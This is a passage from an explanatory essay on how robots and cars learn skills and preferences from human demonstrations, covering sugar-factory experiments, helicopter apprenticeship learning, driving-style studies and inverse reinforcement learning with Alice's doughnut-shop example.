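Buchner and colleagues, including Berry, used this idea to explain why better managers gave worse answers. A manager who keeps the factory near 9,000 tons sees the same few situations repeatedly, while one who keeps missing sees many more of the 144 possible combinations of output and workers. The questions are drawn from all the combinations, so the worse manager has seen more of the answers. In their experiments, people who controlled the factory better had seen fewer different combinations, and people who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly. They expected better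 managers to give worse answers only in the middle of learning, because someone who has learned nothing will do badly at both tasks and someone who has worked out the equation will do well at both.

People performing a task are surrounded by reminders of how they learned it, such as the screen and the keys. Shanks and St. John point out that a request to describe the rules provides few of these reminders, so it may be a less sensitive test of what people know. Buchner and colleagues' experiment happened to include a partial test of this. Half of their questions showed a run of previous turns in the same layout as the task. Students got 2.6 of these right on average, not detectably more than the 2.4 they got right on the plainer ones. Making the questions look more like the task did little to bring out hidden knowledge, although neither kind asked people what they would do next if they were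 running the factory.

In 1988, Hayes and Broadbent reported stronger evidence that people have a separate, unconscious way of learning. They asked people to make a simulated person friendly by choosing how to treat it. The simulated person responded to the latest choice in an easy version, and to the choice before that in a hard version. When the rule changed partway through, people had more trouble adjusting in the hard version. When they also had to produce random letters or digits, which occupies conscious attention, they had more trouble in the easy version. We would expect this if people learn the easy version consciously and the hard one unconsciously. But Green and Shanks could not reproduce either result in 1993, and suspected that the original analysis had included people who had learned very little before the rule changed.

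This dispute matters to robot designers. If people cannot consciously access some of what they learn, better questions will not help and designers will need demonstrations. If the questions were poor, better ones might be enough. The sugar factory evidence does not settle which is true, and it is too weak to justify giving up on questions.

People who were told how the system worked could not use this to control it better, but a program given the equation could follow the halfway rule from its first turn, without seeing anyone else run the factory. A machine needs demonstrations most when nobody can write down such an equation or say what to do.

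### Copying pilots in a simulator

Flying an aircraft is a better example of a skill that is hard to write down. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) built an autopilot from recordings of people flying in a simulator. According to *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples*, a later paper on the same approach, three people each flew a simulated Cessna 150, a small propeller aircraft, 30 times along the same route. The simulator recorded the state of the aircraft and what the pilot did with the controls.

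A learning program turned these recordings into decision trees, each a series of questions about measurements that ends in an action. For example, if the aircraft is below a certain height and climbing too slowly, the action might be to raise the nose. The researchers converted the trees into an autopilot and used it to fly the simulator. This was an early use of behavioural cloning.

The early autopilots could complete a whole flight, even though nobody had programmed any aerodynamics into them. But their rules were hard to understand, and the autopilots performed poorly under disturbances and in conditions that differed from those in the recordings.

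The sugar factory shows how a program can copy a skilled person accurately and still fail. Suppose there are no random changes, and an expert manager holds output at 9,000 tons by employing 900 workers on every turn. A program that learns from this record will do the same, and will match the expert until something pushes output down to 6,000 tons. Output will then swing between 12,000 and 6,000 tons forever. The expert would have known how to recover, but never needed to, so the record contains no example of it. Skilled performance provides little information about the situations that skilled people avoid, which is also why the best managers could answer fewer questions.

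In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut (2003) tried to make the autopilots more robust by learning a pilot's goals separately from the control skill needed to reach them. A goal might be a particular rate of climb, and the skill would be the control movements that achieve it. Their system could then reuse what it had learned on a route that included new manoeuvres.

It also worked better when they allowed for the pilots' reaction times. A pilot responds to what the aircraft was doing a moment ago, and the recordings include this delay, which an autopilot should not copy. A program that matches each action to the situation at that instant will learn to respond to the wrong thing.

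Imitation learning has since moved from simulators to robots in homes. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that can control a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Systems like this use large neural networks instead of decision trees, and learn from many hours of recordings, often of people steering robots by remote control. In 2025 and 2026, such robots could fold clothes and clear tables, but they were still less reliable with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar rooms. Some developers add practice by trial and error to the demonstrations.

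### Finding the path an expert meant to fly

A program that copies a pilot's every action will also copy the pilot's mistakes. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) wanted to teach a radio-controlled helicopter stunts that even an expert could not perform perfectly. The expert, whom Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* identifies as Garett Oku, made different mistakes on different attempts. The researchers reasoned that several flawed flights might together reveal the path he had intended, even though he had never flown it.

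Averaging the flights does not work, because the expert's timing varied from one flight to the next. Suppose that in two flights the helicopter takes two seconds to climb to 10 metres and two seconds to come down, but it reaches the top after three seconds in one flight and after five in the other. Averaging the heights at each moment gives a path that rises to only 5 metres, stays there for two seconds and then comes down.

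Abbeel and colleagues instead assumed that there was one hidden path behind all the flights:

recorded position = intended position at the matching moment + slow drift + random error

The full version also covers the helicopter's speed, its orientation and the pilot's control movements. The drift is there because even an expert gradually wanders off the spot during a stunt, and these errors last too long to be treated as independent from one moment to the next. The method then works as follows:

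1. The expert flies the stunt about ten times, and the researchers keep the best flights, usually about five.
2. The program makes an initial guess at the intended path.
3. It stretches or compresses each flight in time until it matches this path as closely as possible.
4. With the flights lined up, it estimates a new path that best explains all of them, along with how much error each measurement contains.
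5. It repeats the last two steps, since a better path gives a better alignment and a better alignment gives a better path.

The path must also be one a helicopter can fly. The researchers began with a rough model of the helicopter's motion that made large errors during violent manoeuvres. After aligning the flights, they could see which errors recurred at the same point in every flight and correct the model there.

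The expert also gave some instructions in words. He could not write down the whole path for a flip, but he knew the helicopter should stay in one place while flipping. The program treated this as more evidence about the intended path, with some tolerance, because a helicopter cannot flip without moving at all. For loops, he said the helicopter should stay in a single vertical plane.

This advice matters because combining flights removes only some kinds of error. If five flights are each about 2 metres off in unrelated directions, their average will typically be off by about 0.9 metres (2 / √5). But if the expert drifts 2 metres to the left every time, the average will also be 2 metres too far left. Only the statement that the helicopter should stay in place could show that the drift was a mistake.

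The paths the program found had rounder and more consistent loops than the expert's own, although nobody had told the program that loops should be round. A controller then flew the helicopter along these paths. On its first attempt at a full airshow, the helicopter was typically 3.29 metres from the intended path. This fell to 1.75 metres after the researchers used data from its flights to improve their model. The expert agreed that the helicopter flew better than it had in his demonstrations. His opinion is better evidence than the distances, which measure how closely the helicopter followed the program's own path.

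The researchers had also tried repeatedly to specify a path by hand for a stunt called the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail pointing at the ground. They failed every time. When the path was instead learned from demonstrations, with a little help from words, the helicopter flew it on the first attempt.

### Knowing how and knowing what one wants

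All of these people knew the main goal of their task but could not fully describe how to achieve it. The experimenters told the factory managers to aim for 9,000 tons, the simulator pilots all had the same flight plan, and the helicopter expert knew which stunt he was trying to fly. Evidence that people cannot describe their skills is therefore not evidence that they cannot describe what they want. For example, a cyclist who cannot explain how they balance can still say that they are going to the station and would like to avoid the main road.

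The helicopter comes closest to closing this gap, because the program recovered an intention that no single flight had achieved. But this was possible only because everyone agreed on what a good flip looks like, so the researchers could pick the best five of the ten flights and knew that drifting was an error and not a personal style. When they taught the helicopter to land without engine power, they slowed down the expert's best demonstration so that the helicopter would not still be moving forwards at the end. They could not have made that correction without already knowing what a good landing was. The helicopter then landed 25 times without damage.

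This is much harder with the mug. Suppose a person carries it past their laptop five times, at distances of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 centimetres. The helicopter method would treat these as imperfect attempts at a single distance of about 30 centimetres. That may be right if the person has an unsteady hand. But they may be happy with any distance above 10 centimetres, or want more room when the mug is full. Nobody else can pick out the person's best demonstrations, because which ones are best depends on the preference the robot is trying to learn. Combining demonstrations from different people could be even worse. If one person goes to the left of the laptop and another to the right, the average path goes straight over it.

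The helicopter also did not need to learn how its expert would trade one thing off against another. Its reward function penalised it for leaving the path, and Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked well. This made the helicopter easier to fly, but we can learn little from their success about whether a program can recover the weights that make up a preference. Those weights matter when the robot has to choose, such as when it can keep coffee away from the laptop only by carrying it close to someone's face.

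Sometimes a program can learn the skill from a demonstration and get the goal from someone's instructions. In a stunt called chaos, the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning. The expert demonstrated only the flips. The researchers redesigned the controller so that it could flip the helicopter whichever way the nose was pointing, then set the spin rate to 320 degrees per second. Similarly, a household robot could learn from a demonstration how to hold a full mug level, and someone could tell it which way to carry the mug.

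Skill and preference are not always this easy to separate. A pilot who levels off gently may want a comfortable flight, or may be unable to level off any faster without losing control. The same question arises when a program tries to learn a reward function from someone's driving. One way to find out is to show people performances they could not produce themselves. If the pilot watches a sharper manoeuvre and prefers it, they probably fly gently because their skill is limited. The helicopter expert made a similar judgement when he agreed that the computer had flown better than he had, recognising what he wanted although he had never managed to demonstrate it.

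## Cars that learn from drivers

Most adults can drive, and they do it in noticeably different ways. One driver keeps to the slow lane and leaves a long gap to the car ahead, another changes lanes to save a minute, and both usually arrive safely. Abbeel and Ng used driving as their example of trade-offs that are hard to write down. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write a reward function for "driving well".

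Abbeel and Ng suggest that when people drive, they are perhaps trying to maximise their "personal happiness". That goal may be easy to state in English, but it is much harder to turn into a formula based on features a program can measure, so engineers often adjusted the formula's weights by hand until the machine behaved as they wanted. Abbeel and Ng's method avoids this by matching the average values of those features in a recorded driver's behaviour.

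### Matching a driver's averages

The designer first chooses the features, such as which lane the car is in and how far away the nearest car is. The program averages each feature over the demonstrations, then searches for a way of driving with the same averages:

1. It starts with any way of driving and measures its averages in a simulator.
2. It looks for the weights that put the driver as far ahead as possible of every attempt so far.
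3. If even the largest possible lead is tiny, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it uses reinforcement learning to find the way of driving that scores highest with those weights. It adds this to the list of attempts and returns to step 2.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay on AI alignment, describes this as two programs working against each other. One looks for a rule that tells the driver's driving apart from every attempt so far, and the other looks for a new attempt that the rule will classify as the driver's.

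Suppose there are only two features, the share of time the car spends in the fast lane and the share it spends close behind another car. On three recorded trips, a driver spends 50%, 60% and 70% of the time in the fast lane, and 10%, 20% and 30% close behind another car. The averages are 60% and 20%.

The program's first attempt stays in the slow lane and never gets close to another car, so both its averages are zero. The driver's averages are higher, so the weights that best separate the two reward both features, with 0.95 for the fast lane and 0.32 for being close. The second attempt, chosen to suit these weights, spends 80% of the time in the fast lane and 60% close behind another car. The driver spends far less time that close, so the next weights still reward the fast lane, at 0.6, but penalize being close, at −0.8. The third attempt spends 80% of the time in the fast lane and only 10%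 close behind another car.

None of these attempts matches the driver on its own, but a mixture of them does. At the start of each trip, the car picks one at random, with a 25% chance of the first, 25% of the second and 50% of the third.

The table compares the rewards for two possible drivers. Both weight the fast lane at 0.5, but one weights being close at −0.5 and the other at 0.5.

| | Time in fast lane | Time close behind | Reward if driver dislikes being close | Reward if driver likes being close |
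|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| First attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second attempt | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Third attempt | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Mixture | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The mixture earns the same reward as the driver in both cases, and would do so with any other weights, because the reward depends only on the averages. If the match is not exact, the difference in reward is still limited:

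|w · μ(car) − w · μ(driver)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(car) − μ(driver)‖

Here w is the list of weights and μ (mu) is the list of averages. The double bars mean the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If we choose the scale so that the weights have a length of at most 1, the rewards cannot differ by more than the distance between the averages. For example, a car with averages of 0.62 and 0.21 is about 0.022 away from the driver, so its reward is within 0.022 of the driver's whatever the weights are. (Abbeel and Ng add the features up over time and count later moments slightly less, but the argument is the same.)

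The program still has not determined whether the driver likes being close to other cars. The weight it used changed from 0.32 to −0.8 during the search, but neither number estimates what the driver wants.

The method's guarantee also has limits. If the driver dislikes being close to other cars and got close only through inattention, the third attempt would suit them better than the mixture, which reproduces their inattention. On a quarter of its trips, the mixture also spends 60% of the time close behind another car, although the driver never exceeded 30%. The guarantee does not cover someone who finds one long spell of this worse than several short ones, because their reward is not a simple weighted sum. Nor does it fully cover a driver who cares about something missing from the list of features.

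Abbeel and Ng also allow the designer to look through the attempts and pick one. At least one attempt will do at least nearly as well as the driver, whatever the driver's weights are. But to pick it, the designer must be able to recognise the driving they want when they see it.

### Five ways to drive

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a simulated motorway, where the car travelled at 56 mph, faster than all the other traffic. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. Some styles were deliberately bad, to test whether the program would copy those too. After 30 rounds of the search, they chose one of the program's attempts by inspection. The table shows how closely that attempt's averages matched the demonstrations.

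| Style | Time in collision, driver | Time in collision, program | Time in right lane, driver | Time in right lane, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer lanes further right | 0% | 0.01% | 59.8% | 60.4% |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29.1% | 26.7% |
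| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |

The weights behind these results mostly made sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. In the first style, the program gave collisions a negative weight and the right lane the largest positive one. But it gave the middle and left lanes almost identical weights (0.0078 and 0.0077), even though the driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left.

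This tested whether a driving style chosen in advance could be copied. The speed was fixed, so the test could not show how anyone trades speed against safety. It also did not require anyone to ride in the car and say whether they liked it.

### Drivers who preferred a different style

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people want a car that copies their driving. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator with a classroom projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. On a later date, they returned as passengers and experienced four driving tasks, each in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's.

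The students did not know that one of the styles was theirs. In a pilot study, some people had recognised their own driving from its quirks, such as braking too early because the pedal was stiff. The researchers therefore changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed out some of the steering. They also gave each style a defensiveness score based on measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at junctions.

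Nine of the 15 students preferred a different style from their own in at least one task. Overall, the students preferred styles significantly more defensive than their own. The difference was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in a third, where a slow car forced the driver to change lanes, the preferred styles were less defensive than the students' own. Several students had driven more cautiously in that task than the supposedly defensive car. One of them complained that the car had left more room than they would have, although it was repeating their own driving exactly.

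The students also tended to think the style they preferred was their own. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of them gave their highest rating to the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% misidentified the closest style. Random guessing among the four styles would be wrong 75% of the time, so they had only a rough idea of how they drove. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but at only 0.40 with that of their actual driving.

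Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the correlation doesn't show whether the preference or the belief about their own driving came first. Someone who considers themselves a good driver may enjoy a ride and conclude that they drive that way. The sample was also small, and the main statistical test used about 60 comparisons from only 15 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

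### What "drive like me" gets wrong

If these results are right, a car could learn the wrong preferences from both its owner's driving and their instructions. Recordings of the owner's driving contain shorter gaps than the owner wants as a passenger. If the owner says "drive like me", a car that follows this literally will use the same recordings, so the instruction and the demonstration would agree even though both were wrong.

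The guarantee about matching averages still holds, but it is less useful. It applies to any weights, including those the owner has as a passenger, so the car will be as good as their own driving by a passenger's standards. In the earlier example, an owner who dislikes being close behind another car when riding as a passenger gets 0.20 from a copy of their own driving but would get 0.35 from the third attempt.

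"Drive like me" may still be a useful instruction if the car doesn't take it literally. An owner asked how much space they leave will describe what they believe they do, which may be close to what they want. Similarly, the stockings shoppers were probably wrong about what had influenced them but right about what they wanted. Basu and colleagues did not test whether such descriptions match what people want, because their students rated rides and did not describe the driving they wanted.

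### Later studies of people's own driving

*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic simulator that moved with the car. The researchers secretly recorded people steering along a winding rural road while the computer controlled the speed, then played the recording back as an automated drive. People also experienced a passive style, a sporty one and one that kept to the centre of the lane. The 32 people who finished rated the passive style 8.40 out of 10 for comfort on average and their own driving 7.06. Only the sporty style scored lower, at 5.80. Just 18% clearly recognised their own driving.

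In this study, the passive style moved away from oncoming lorries, and people were about as relaxed when a lorry passed as when the road was clear. With the other three styles, lorries made them significantly less relaxed. Only 15% said they had clearly noticed differences in how the car reacted to oncoming traffic. This looks like a latent preference, which the researchers found by asking people how relaxed they were, without asking why. The passive style was also gentler in other ways, so moving aside may not be the only reason people stayed relaxed.

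Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation*, found something closer to the opposite. In another moving simulator, people pressed one button when they found the automated driving pleasant and another when they didn't. They pressed the positive button more often for their own driving (an average of 0.70 times per road condition) than for two artificial styles that imitated human drivers, one slow (0.59) and one fast (0.56). Only the difference from the fast style was statistically significant.

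Speed alone cannot explain that difference, because people's own driving averaged 20.6 metres per second and the fast style 21.1. The slow style averaged 18.5, but it kept nearer the edge of the road, and in towns it received more negative presses than people's own driving. These roads also had no moving traffic, so the simulated car could not follow anyone too closely, whereas Basu and colleagues based much of their defensiveness score on the distance to other cars. The two studies' results may therefore differ partly because they measured different things, and because people can prefer their own driving to a poor alternative but still prefer a good alternative to their own driving.

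Age may also matter. Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Hartwich and others in which drivers aged 25 to 45 found their own style more comfortable, while those over 60 preferred other people's. The older drivers may have wanted a car that made up for changes in their driving. But such changes cannot explain why many of the students in Basu and colleagues' study, most of whom were under 25, also preferred another style.

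In the most recent of these studies, people could adjust the car themselves instead of choosing from a few fixed styles. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 14 people to drive in a moving simulator and then use a touchscreen to set how an automated car should accelerate, follow and overtake. The driving they settled on was slower and smoother than their own, with larger gaps and a more central position in the lane. Some of these differences may not have been their choice. The settings did not include lane position, for example, and a computer may steer more steadily than a person whatever the settings are.

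### Why a passenger might want something else

One explanation is that being driven is a different experience from driving. A driver who brakes late knows the car is about to slow down, but a passenger has to wait and see. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. The difference may extend beyond driving style, since every participant interviewed for *When the Environment Becomes the Interface* (2026) wanted different cabin surroundings as a passenger. One found coloured lighting distracting while driving but would want it when the car drove itself. If this explanation is right, the demonstration does show a real preference, but it is the person's preference as a driver, and a self-driving car has to suit them as a passenger.

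People may also want caution from a machine they do not yet trust. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), a pedestrian made people very uncomfortable when the car drove dynamically but had no effect when it drove calmly. Some participants said seeing the calm car brake in good time had increased their trust. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that people may accept more aggressive driving as they come to trust automated cars. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same passengers for months, but these studies lasted hours or days.

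The simulators could have caused some of the effect. People may misjudge their speed when the seat does not move, or take more risks because nobody can get hurt, and then have to sit through a recording of driving they would never do on a road. A moving simulator helps with the first problem but not the second. Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues describe a test-track experiment by Yusof and others in which both thrill-seeking and cautious people gave a defensive automated style better ratings over speed humps. This suggests that people also like a calm ride in a real vehicle, although the experiment did not compare the automated style with participants' own driving.

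Some people may also have disliked the mistakes in their driving more than its style. Haselberger and colleagues played back people's steering exactly as recorded, and people rated it less reliable than the style that held the centre of the lane. Unsteady steering would explain the lower rating, even if the driver and the passenger wanted the same thing.

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) found that when a driver's own interest conflicts with everyone else's, people program their vehicles to be more cooperative than they would be if they were driving. The researchers' explanation is that small, immediate selfish gains are less prominent when someone sets the rules in advance. The 1,225 volunteers took part in computerised experiments, not on the road (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead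 of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making*, 2019). A person who never lets anyone merge in front of them might therefore want a car that does. But that choice, made calmly in advance, may not be their real preference, since they may resent it when they are late for work.

### Correcting a demonstration

A person's driving could still be a useful demonstration if it differs predictably from how they want to be driven. Suppose three people leave gaps of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 seconds behind the car ahead when they drive, and want gaps of 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 seconds as passengers. A car could learn each person's gap and add 0.6 seconds. If all three want 1.8 seconds, the manufacturer can set that gap without any demonstrations. If the person who leaves the shortest gap wants the longest one, adding a fixed amount would give most of them the wrong gap.

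Shah and colleagues report that the driving people chose was often inversely related to the way they drove. This sounds like the last of these cases, but their measure may not distinguish it from the first. If they standardised the two sets of measurements together, they would have compared each gap with the average of all six, 1.5 seconds. All three people in the example would then be below average as drivers and above average as passengers. Each would appear to want the opposite of what they do, even though the person who leaves the most space as a driver still wants the most as a passenger.

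*MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that can make this kind of correction. It represents a person's driving style with three numbers, learned from their speed, following distance and lane changes. It can shift those numbers to make the car more cautious or more aggressive while keeping the person's other habits, such as time spent in the left lane. In a test with 24 people, the system imitated their driving and produced more cautious and more aggressive versions of it.

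Some people preferred a style like their own more than others did, depending on their personality, whether they tended to drive fast and how similar the car's driving seemed to them. One correction is therefore unlikely to suit everyone. A car could start with a slightly more cautious version of its owner's driving, then let the owner adjust it from the passenger seat.

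## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

A car can correct its owner's driving only if someone decides which parts need correcting. The students in the simulator could decide this themselves, because they rode in the car and rated it. A program that has only a record of what a person did must work out which parts of the behaviour show what the person wants and which are mistakes.

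*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives a simple example. Alice is looking for somewhere to have lunch. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but shortly before she gets there she turns into a doughnut shop. The shop has another branch closer to where she started. Her walk is odd whichever place she wanted, because she stopped short of the café and could have had a doughnut sooner at the other branch.

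### One walk, several explanations

Each row of the table describes a person who would take this walk.

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Doughnuts, especially from the second branch | She does whatever she likes best |
| Lunch at the café | She plans to go there but gives in to temptation on the way |
| To avoid doughnuts, especially from the second branch | She does whatever she likes least |

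The walk fits the last explanation as well as it fits the others, even though the last one sounds absurd. A robot that fetches Alice's lunch should bring a doughnut only if the first explanation is right.

Evans and colleagues explain temptation with hyperbolic discounting, a theory about how people value things they have to wait for. In its simplest form, a person divides the value of an outcome by 1 + d, where d is the delay, here measured in days. Such a person will take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, since 110/2 is 55. But they will choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, since 110/32 is more than 100/31. When the 30th day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

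Suppose Alice gains 10 points when she eats a doughnut and loses 9 one step later, when she regrets it. Lunch at the café is worth 12 points. At the start, she is three steps from the second doughnut shop and five from the café.

| | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 10/4 − 9/5 = 0.7 | 12/6 = 2 |
| Value at the shop door | 10/1 − 9/2 = 5.5 | 12/3 = 4 |
| Value without discounting | 10 − 9 = 1 | 12 |

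Alice sets off for the café because she values it more at the start, but when she reaches the door of the doughnut shop, she values a doughnut more and stops there. If the nearer branch is two steps from the start, its value from the start is about 1.1, which is also less than the café's.

Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she does not predict that she will change her mind. Beth has the same tastes but does predict the change. She knows that the direct route will end in a doughnut, so at the start she values that route at only 0.7. If a seven-step route to the café avoids the shop, she values it at 12/8, or 1.5, and takes it. If a program did not account for temptation, Beth would seem to be walking further than necessary for no reason.

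### When different rewards fit the same behaviour

Even if Alice never made mistakes, some doubt about what she wants would remain. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether any amount of the available kind of data could single out one answer. As The Gradient points out, any behaviour is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere. A program that looks only for a reward function that makes Alice's walk optimal could therefore infer that she wants nothing.

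*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy, and suggests choosing the reward function that puts the observed behaviour furthest ahead of the alternatives. The lecture slides from Brown University add a cap on the rewards, since without one a program could double the lead by doubling every reward. These rules are sensible, but they come from the designer, not the data. A person may only slightly prefer one lunch to another, and the method would still choose the rewards that make the gap as large as possible.

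The noisily rational model rules out the zero reward for anyone who behaves consistently, because someone who wanted nothing would choose at random. It still leaves more than one possible reward function. Suppose a reward function gives Alice 3 points whenever she enters the high street and takes 3 away whenever she leaves it. If every route starts and ends outside the high street, these points cancel out, so they cannot affect which route she takes. Ng, Harada and Russell described the general version of this, called potential shaping, in 1999.

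Not all of these ambiguities matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which changes to a reward function different kinds of data can never reveal, and which of those changes would affect how the function is later used. For example, the points for the high street are harmless if a robot only needs to choose a route.

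Other ambiguities matter only when the situation changes. Suppose Alice takes a bus that goes to the café half the time and to a park the other half, and her choices show that the ride is worth 4 points to her on average. The café might be worth 8 and the park nothing, or each might be worth 4. A robot can decide whether to put her on this bus without determining which is true. But if the company changes the route so that the bus always goes to the park, the ride is worth either nothing or 4, and her old choices don't show which.

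Watching Alice in different surroundings can help reveal what she wants. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that, for people who choose in a noisily rational way, demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to a constant. So can demonstrations by someone who discounts the future at two different known rates. But these results require knowing in advance how the person turns preferences into behaviour, and that is in doubt with Alice.

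### When the decision process is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a program could learn if it knew neither what a person wants nor how they decide. They write a person's behaviour as:

π = p(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program already knows perfectly what the person would do in every situation, written π (pi), so it has nothing left to learn by watching. It must still split π into a reward function, R, and a decision process, or planner, p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases.

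It can always do this in at least three ways:

- The person wants nothing, and would behave like this whatever they wanted.
- The person gets a point for doing exactly what they do in each situation, and always takes the action that scores highest.
- The person loses a point for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action that scores lowest.

In fact, every possible reward function fits. For any R, there is a decision process that ignores R and produces the observed behaviour.

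The program cannot protect the person by being cautious, either. Suppose a robot must bring Alice a doughnut or a salad. One is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but the robot doesn't know which. If it always brings salad, she may lose 2 points, the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin, she will lose 1 point on average, whichever she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, no policy can guarantee a loss of less than half the maximum.

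When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. They measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Any pair of p and R that fits the data can generate the behaviour with a few extra lines of code to apply p to R, so the behaviour is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Each of the three pairs in the list needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines, so all three are about as simple as any pair that fits the data can be.

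Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. If a person wants R and chooses actions by method p, someone who wanted the reverse of R and always acted against their own wishes would behave identically, and describing that second person takes only two extra minus signs.

By contrast, a plausible account of a real person is probably complicated. One study found that thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of p would have to include the strength of this bias for each product, along with every other bias. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of their argument is a conjecture. Their results also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right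 answer has the shortest code, though only someone who already knew the right answer could do this.

They conclude that a program instead needs a normative assumption about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we cannot work out how things ought to be solely from facts about how they are.

The result is less alarming than it may sound, because nobody building a robot would seriously consider an owner who always does the opposite of what they want. Assuming that people get what they want more often than chance would predict rules out that owner, as well as the person who wants nothing. It does not rule out the person who wants to do exactly what they do, because such a person would succeed every time. To exclude this possibility, a designer has to assume that people sometimes make mistakes, and say something about what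 those mistakes look like. The noisily rational model treats mistakes as random. If Alice stops for a doughnut every day, a program using that model will conclude that she likes doughnuts best.

### More situations and more practice

A designer who is willing to rule out absurd explanations can learn a lot by changing the situation. If the doughnut shop on Alice's route closes, leaving only the other branch, someone who loves doughnuts will probably go there, while a tempted dieter will reach the café. This still doesn't distinguish the doughnut lover from her opposite, who would also go to the other branch, but few designers would worry about that.

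Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a program that acts for a person in one task after another. When the program surprises the person by doing worse than they would have done, the person demonstrates what they wanted. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low. Counting surprises is a good test if the person would have done the task well. But if Alice would have bought a doughnut, a program that buys her one does not surprise her, even if she regrets eating it.

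The way people's choices improve with practice can also be evidence of what they want. Someone new to a town may take a bad route to the café at first and a better one every week. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer a reward function from someone who is still learning. In one version, the learner's choices gradually approach those of the noisily rational model. In another, the learner has "no regret", meaning that their average shortfall, compared with the best fixed way of behaving, shrinks towards zero. For each kind of learner, the researchers prove either that particular inference methods have guarantees or that no such guarantee is possible.

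This approach assumes that people will eventually act nearly optimally, rather than that they already do. It suits someone learning to use a robot arm, whose first demonstrations may be clumsy, but it suits temptation less well. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Ten years of practice may only make this person smoke more consistently, and a program that assumes practice improves choices would treat the later years as the best evidence of what the person wants.

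### Modelling the mistakes

Another option is to build the mistakes people might make into the program. Evans and colleagues wrote a model that includes many possible people, each with their own tastes, beliefs, strength of discounting and amount of random error. Some do not discount at all, while others are naive like Alice or sophisticated like Beth. The model uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each person, given the walk.

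For Alice's walk, the model infers that she either chooses very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, since she set off towards it, but not by enough to resist the shop. In another test, a person went to the doughnut chain twice and to the café once, by the long route. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

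To check whether these inferences were reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked people to make them too. Of the 50 people who saw the same three walks, 27 (54%) thought the walker preferred the café. The researchers point out that this is a majority and close to the model's 59%. But it is also close to an even split.

Their other experiments suggest that people's explanations depend heavily on what they already know about the walker. In one, 120 people saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. When they then saw Alice's or Beth's walk, they rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. In another, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations. They more often said that the walker preferred the second doughnut shop or did not know about the nearer one. People recognised temptation most readily when they already had evidence of what the person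 wanted, and a program learning from a new owner would not have that evidence.

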